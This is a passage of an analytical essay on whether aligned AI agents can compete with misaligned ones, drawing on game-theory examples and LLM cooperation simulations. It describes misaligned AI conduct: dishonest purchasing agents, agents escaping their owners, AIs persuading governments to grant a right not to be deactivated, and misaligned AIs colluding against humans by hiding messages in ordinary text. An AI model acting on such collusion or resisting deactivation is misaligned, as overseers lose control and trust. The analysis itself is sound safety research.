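An aligned agent may be at a disadvantage against an equally capable misaligned one when either can threaten to destroy what they are competing for. Suppose an aligned agent A and a misaligned agent B compete for control of a market, and each values its own control at 10. A values B's control at 7, because A's principal could still trade there. B values A's control at 0, and both value a wrecked market at 0. An attack gives the attacker control 60 per cent of the time and otherwise wrecks the market. If neither attacks, each has a 50 per cent chance of gaining control.

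B expects 6 from attacking and 5 from holding back, so it will attack. A then expects 4.2 if it waits for the attack, 6 if it attacks first, and 7 if it gives up the market. A therefore gives up the market, even though it has the same weapons as B and the first move. The symmetry argument for strategy-stealing assumes that one side's loss is the other's gain, but here both sides lose if the market is wrecked.

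Moral constraints are another exception. An aligned agent that refuses to lie cannot copy a strategy that depends on lying. Better training methods might make it easier to give an agent the right values, but would not remove a disadvantage that comes from the values themselves.

An agent that wants growth for its own sake may be harder still to match. Suppose every agent earns 10 per cent a month on its capital. A misaligned agent that reinvests all its profit grows by 10 per cent a month, while an aligned agent that pays a fifth of its profit to its principal grows by 8 per cent. The aligned agent could reinvest everything and pay its principal later, but the principal may need the money now.

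Bargaining doesn't help much against an agent that values expansion for its own sake, because it would lose by agreeing to slow down. Two rivals that want resources in order to use them have a reason to agree, since a wasteful race hurts them both. People could ban the building of agents that value expansion this way, or limit how fast any agent may grow, but an authority strong enough to enforce this could become oppressive or prevent useful change. Such an authority is less urgently needed if agents can easily defend what they already have, because a fast-growing rival can then take only what nobody has claimed.

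### What it is worth to be trusted

Trustworthy agents can also attract business, and dishonest agents can lose theirs when they are caught. Suppose honest purchasing agents grow by 5 per cent a month and dishonest ones by 7 per cent, but each month a fraction *h* of the dishonest agents are caught and lose everything. Dishonest agents as a group then grow by about 7 per cent minus *h*, which is slower than honest agents if *h* is 3 per cent and faster if *h* is 1 per cent. A fairly low rate of detection can therefore be enough to remove the advantage of dishonesty when agents that are caught lose their whole business.

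Trusted agents may also get access that others do not, such as higher spending limits, confidential information or control of payment systems. Legal standing could also give agents an advantage. An agent whose owner is known can use that owner's bank accounts, sign contracts in the owner's name and rely on the courts if a supplier fails to deliver. An agent that has escaped its owner would need a willing human or a false identity to do the same. Hendrycks warns that this barrier could weaken if AIs persuade governments to grant them rights, such as a right not to be deactivated.

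These advantages go to any agent that others believe is aligned, including compromised agents with valid credentials and agents that have not cheated yet.

### Whether misaligned agents would help one another

Aligned agents might also benefit from divisions among their opponents. If the five misaligned purchasing agents want five different things, each has as much reason to fear the other four as to fear the majority. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that they could still work together. The essay compares humans to a member of a tribe who tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they meet each other more often and understand each other better than they do the tribe, so they divide its land between them.

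Highly capable AIs might have even better ways to reach agreement. The essay suggests that they could inspect one another's code, hide messages in ordinary text, or jointly build a successor that pursues a weighted mixture of their goals. Humans could not safely join such a deal if they could not verify what an AI wanted.

A reply to the essay argues that partly aligned AIs would form the more natural coalition, because they share some concern for humanity. The misaligned ones might form a coalition in response, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War.

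The essay assumes that none of the AIs is reliably aligned and that all of them far surpass humans. In a market with 95 aligned agents and five misaligned ones of similar ability, the aligned agents could inspect code and exchange messages just as easily as the misaligned ones. The aligned agents serve rival principals, but nearly all of those principals would lose if someone seized the payment system. An alliance of misaligned agents is more plausible if they all got their goals from the same flawed model, since they might then have the same goal and nothing to negotiate.

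### Imitation in large and small groups

The arguments so far do not settle whether misaligned agents outcompete aligned ones. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated a related competition between cooperative and selfish strategies. They prompted Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to design strategies for three games. In some prompts they asked for a "collective" strategy, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and in others for a "selfish" one. Each model described its strategy in words and then turned it into a program. The models wrote 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in all.

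Every game lasted 20 rounds. The players could not communicate, and they saw only how many others had cooperated in each earlier round.

- In the public goods game, the total contributed doubled and all players received equal shares.
- In the collective risk game, each player could give up 1 unit to help prevent a disaster. If at least half did so, everyone received 2.
- In the common pool game, players harvested a shared stock. It recovered fully if everyone showed restraint, but a single round in which everyone took the maximum from a full stock destroyed it for good.

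Willis and colleagues first mixed each model's collective and selfish strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They measured welfare on a scale from the lowest possible total payoff (0 per cent) to the highest (100 per cent). In the public goods game, welfare in the Claude and GPT groups collapsed once the share of collective strategies fell to around 40 per cent. Gemini groups did well even when every strategy was selfish, because Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated more readily. In the collective risk game, groups needed between 40 and 50 per cent collective strategies to do well, depending on the model.

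A selfish minority of 5 per cent is far from those collapse points. But a collective majority did not guarantee a good result. In the common pool game, groups of 64 made up entirely of Gemini's collective strategies reached only half of the possible range, while those of Claude and GPT did well at every group size.

The next simulation let successful strategies spread. It had 512 users, each with a model and an attitude, whose agents played in groups of either 4 or 64. After each generation, every user compared payoffs with one randomly chosen peer and copied that peer's model and attitude with probability

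1 / (1 + e^(−β × payoff gap)).

The payoff gap is the peer's payoff minus the user's own, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of selection. With β at 1, a user 0.1 behind its peer switches 52.5 per cent of the time, and a user 0.1 ahead switches 47.5 per cent. This gives the better type an edge of only about 5 per cent per generation. By the selection formula, a constant edge of this size would take a type from 1 per cent to half of the population in about 92 generations, and the simulation ran for 2,000. A small amount of random change in models and attitudes kept any type from disappearing permanently.

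Over the last 100 generations, the averages from 100 runs were:

| Game | Group size | Users with the collective attitude | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish strategies prevailed in all three games, as expected from the theorems on large anonymous populations. The 23 per cent in the collective risk game is no better than the figure of about 24 per cent that would result if nobody contributed.

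Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups partly to selection between groups. If half of all users are collective, a randomly formed group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of containing only collective users, and such groups can earn enough to attract imitators. For a group of 64, the chance is less than 1 in 10^19.

In the public goods game, the incentives also changed with group size. A contributor got back half of each unit in a group of four but only about 3 per cent of it in a group of 64, so a free rider gained almost twice as much from keeping a unit in the larger group. The result therefore doesn't show that size alone favours selfish strategies. A larger project might do better if its benefits to each member did not shrink.

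The pattern was fairly stable. Having each user play 16 games per generation instead of four made almost no difference. Weaker selection (β = 0.25) left more collective users in the groups of 64, but welfare still reached only 19 to 26 per cent. With stronger selection (β = 4), welfare in the common pool game with groups of four rose to 94 per cent even though only 12 per cent of users were collective, because most users had switched to Gemini's selfish strategies, which happened to preserve the stock in small groups. The kind of selfish strategies a model produces can therefore affect welfare more than the number of users who ask for them.

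### Imitation when agents can see a record

In earlier simulations from *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), agents had some information about their partners. Twelve copies of one model started with 10 units each and met in pairs, never with the same partner twice. One agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, which received double that amount. The giver saw what its partner had given in the previous round, what that partner's recipient had given the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. This continued for ten generations.

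Vallinder and Hughes instructed every agent to maximise its own units, yet populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous in three of five runs. In those three runs, the first generation gave away 50 to 54 per cent of its units on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. The researchers suspect that cooperation cannot get started when initial generosity is below some threshold, but five runs are too few to establish this. GPT-4o populations became less generous in all five runs, and Gemini 1.5 Flash populations showed little overall improvement.

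When agents could see records of only one past round instead of three, cooperation grew less among the Claude agents and not at all among the Gemini agents. In another test, agents could punish a partner by spending units to destroy twice as many of the partner's. Claude populations did better with this option, although they used it in only 0.06 per cent of meetings. Gemini agents used it in 14 per cent of meetings and ended up much poorer.

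These results suggest that selection need not favour selfish behaviour when agents can respond to a partner's record, which they could not do in the simulations by Willis and colleagues. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different games, models and group sizes. Vallinder and Hughes also put only one model in each population, so they did not test whether cooperative agents could resist invasion by agents running on a different model.

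Neither study included agents that were misaligned in the strict sense of working against their own users. The selfish strategies in the simulations by Willis and colleagues did what their users asked, and they spread because other users chose to copy them. This kind of spread is a danger for a market of purchasing agents even if every agent obeys its user. An agent that worked against its own user would have to hide that to be copied, which could slow its spread.

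The simulations also leave out much of what might favour aligned agents. In the study by Willis and colleagues, users could learn a peer's payoff, model and attitude, but not the specific strategy the peer's agent followed. No user stayed with a familiar product or paid anything to switch, and the agents could not exclude a cheat, sue it or warn others about it. A closer test would start with a few deceptive agents in a large aligned population, let owners see complaints as well as profits, and vary how often the deceptive agents are caught.
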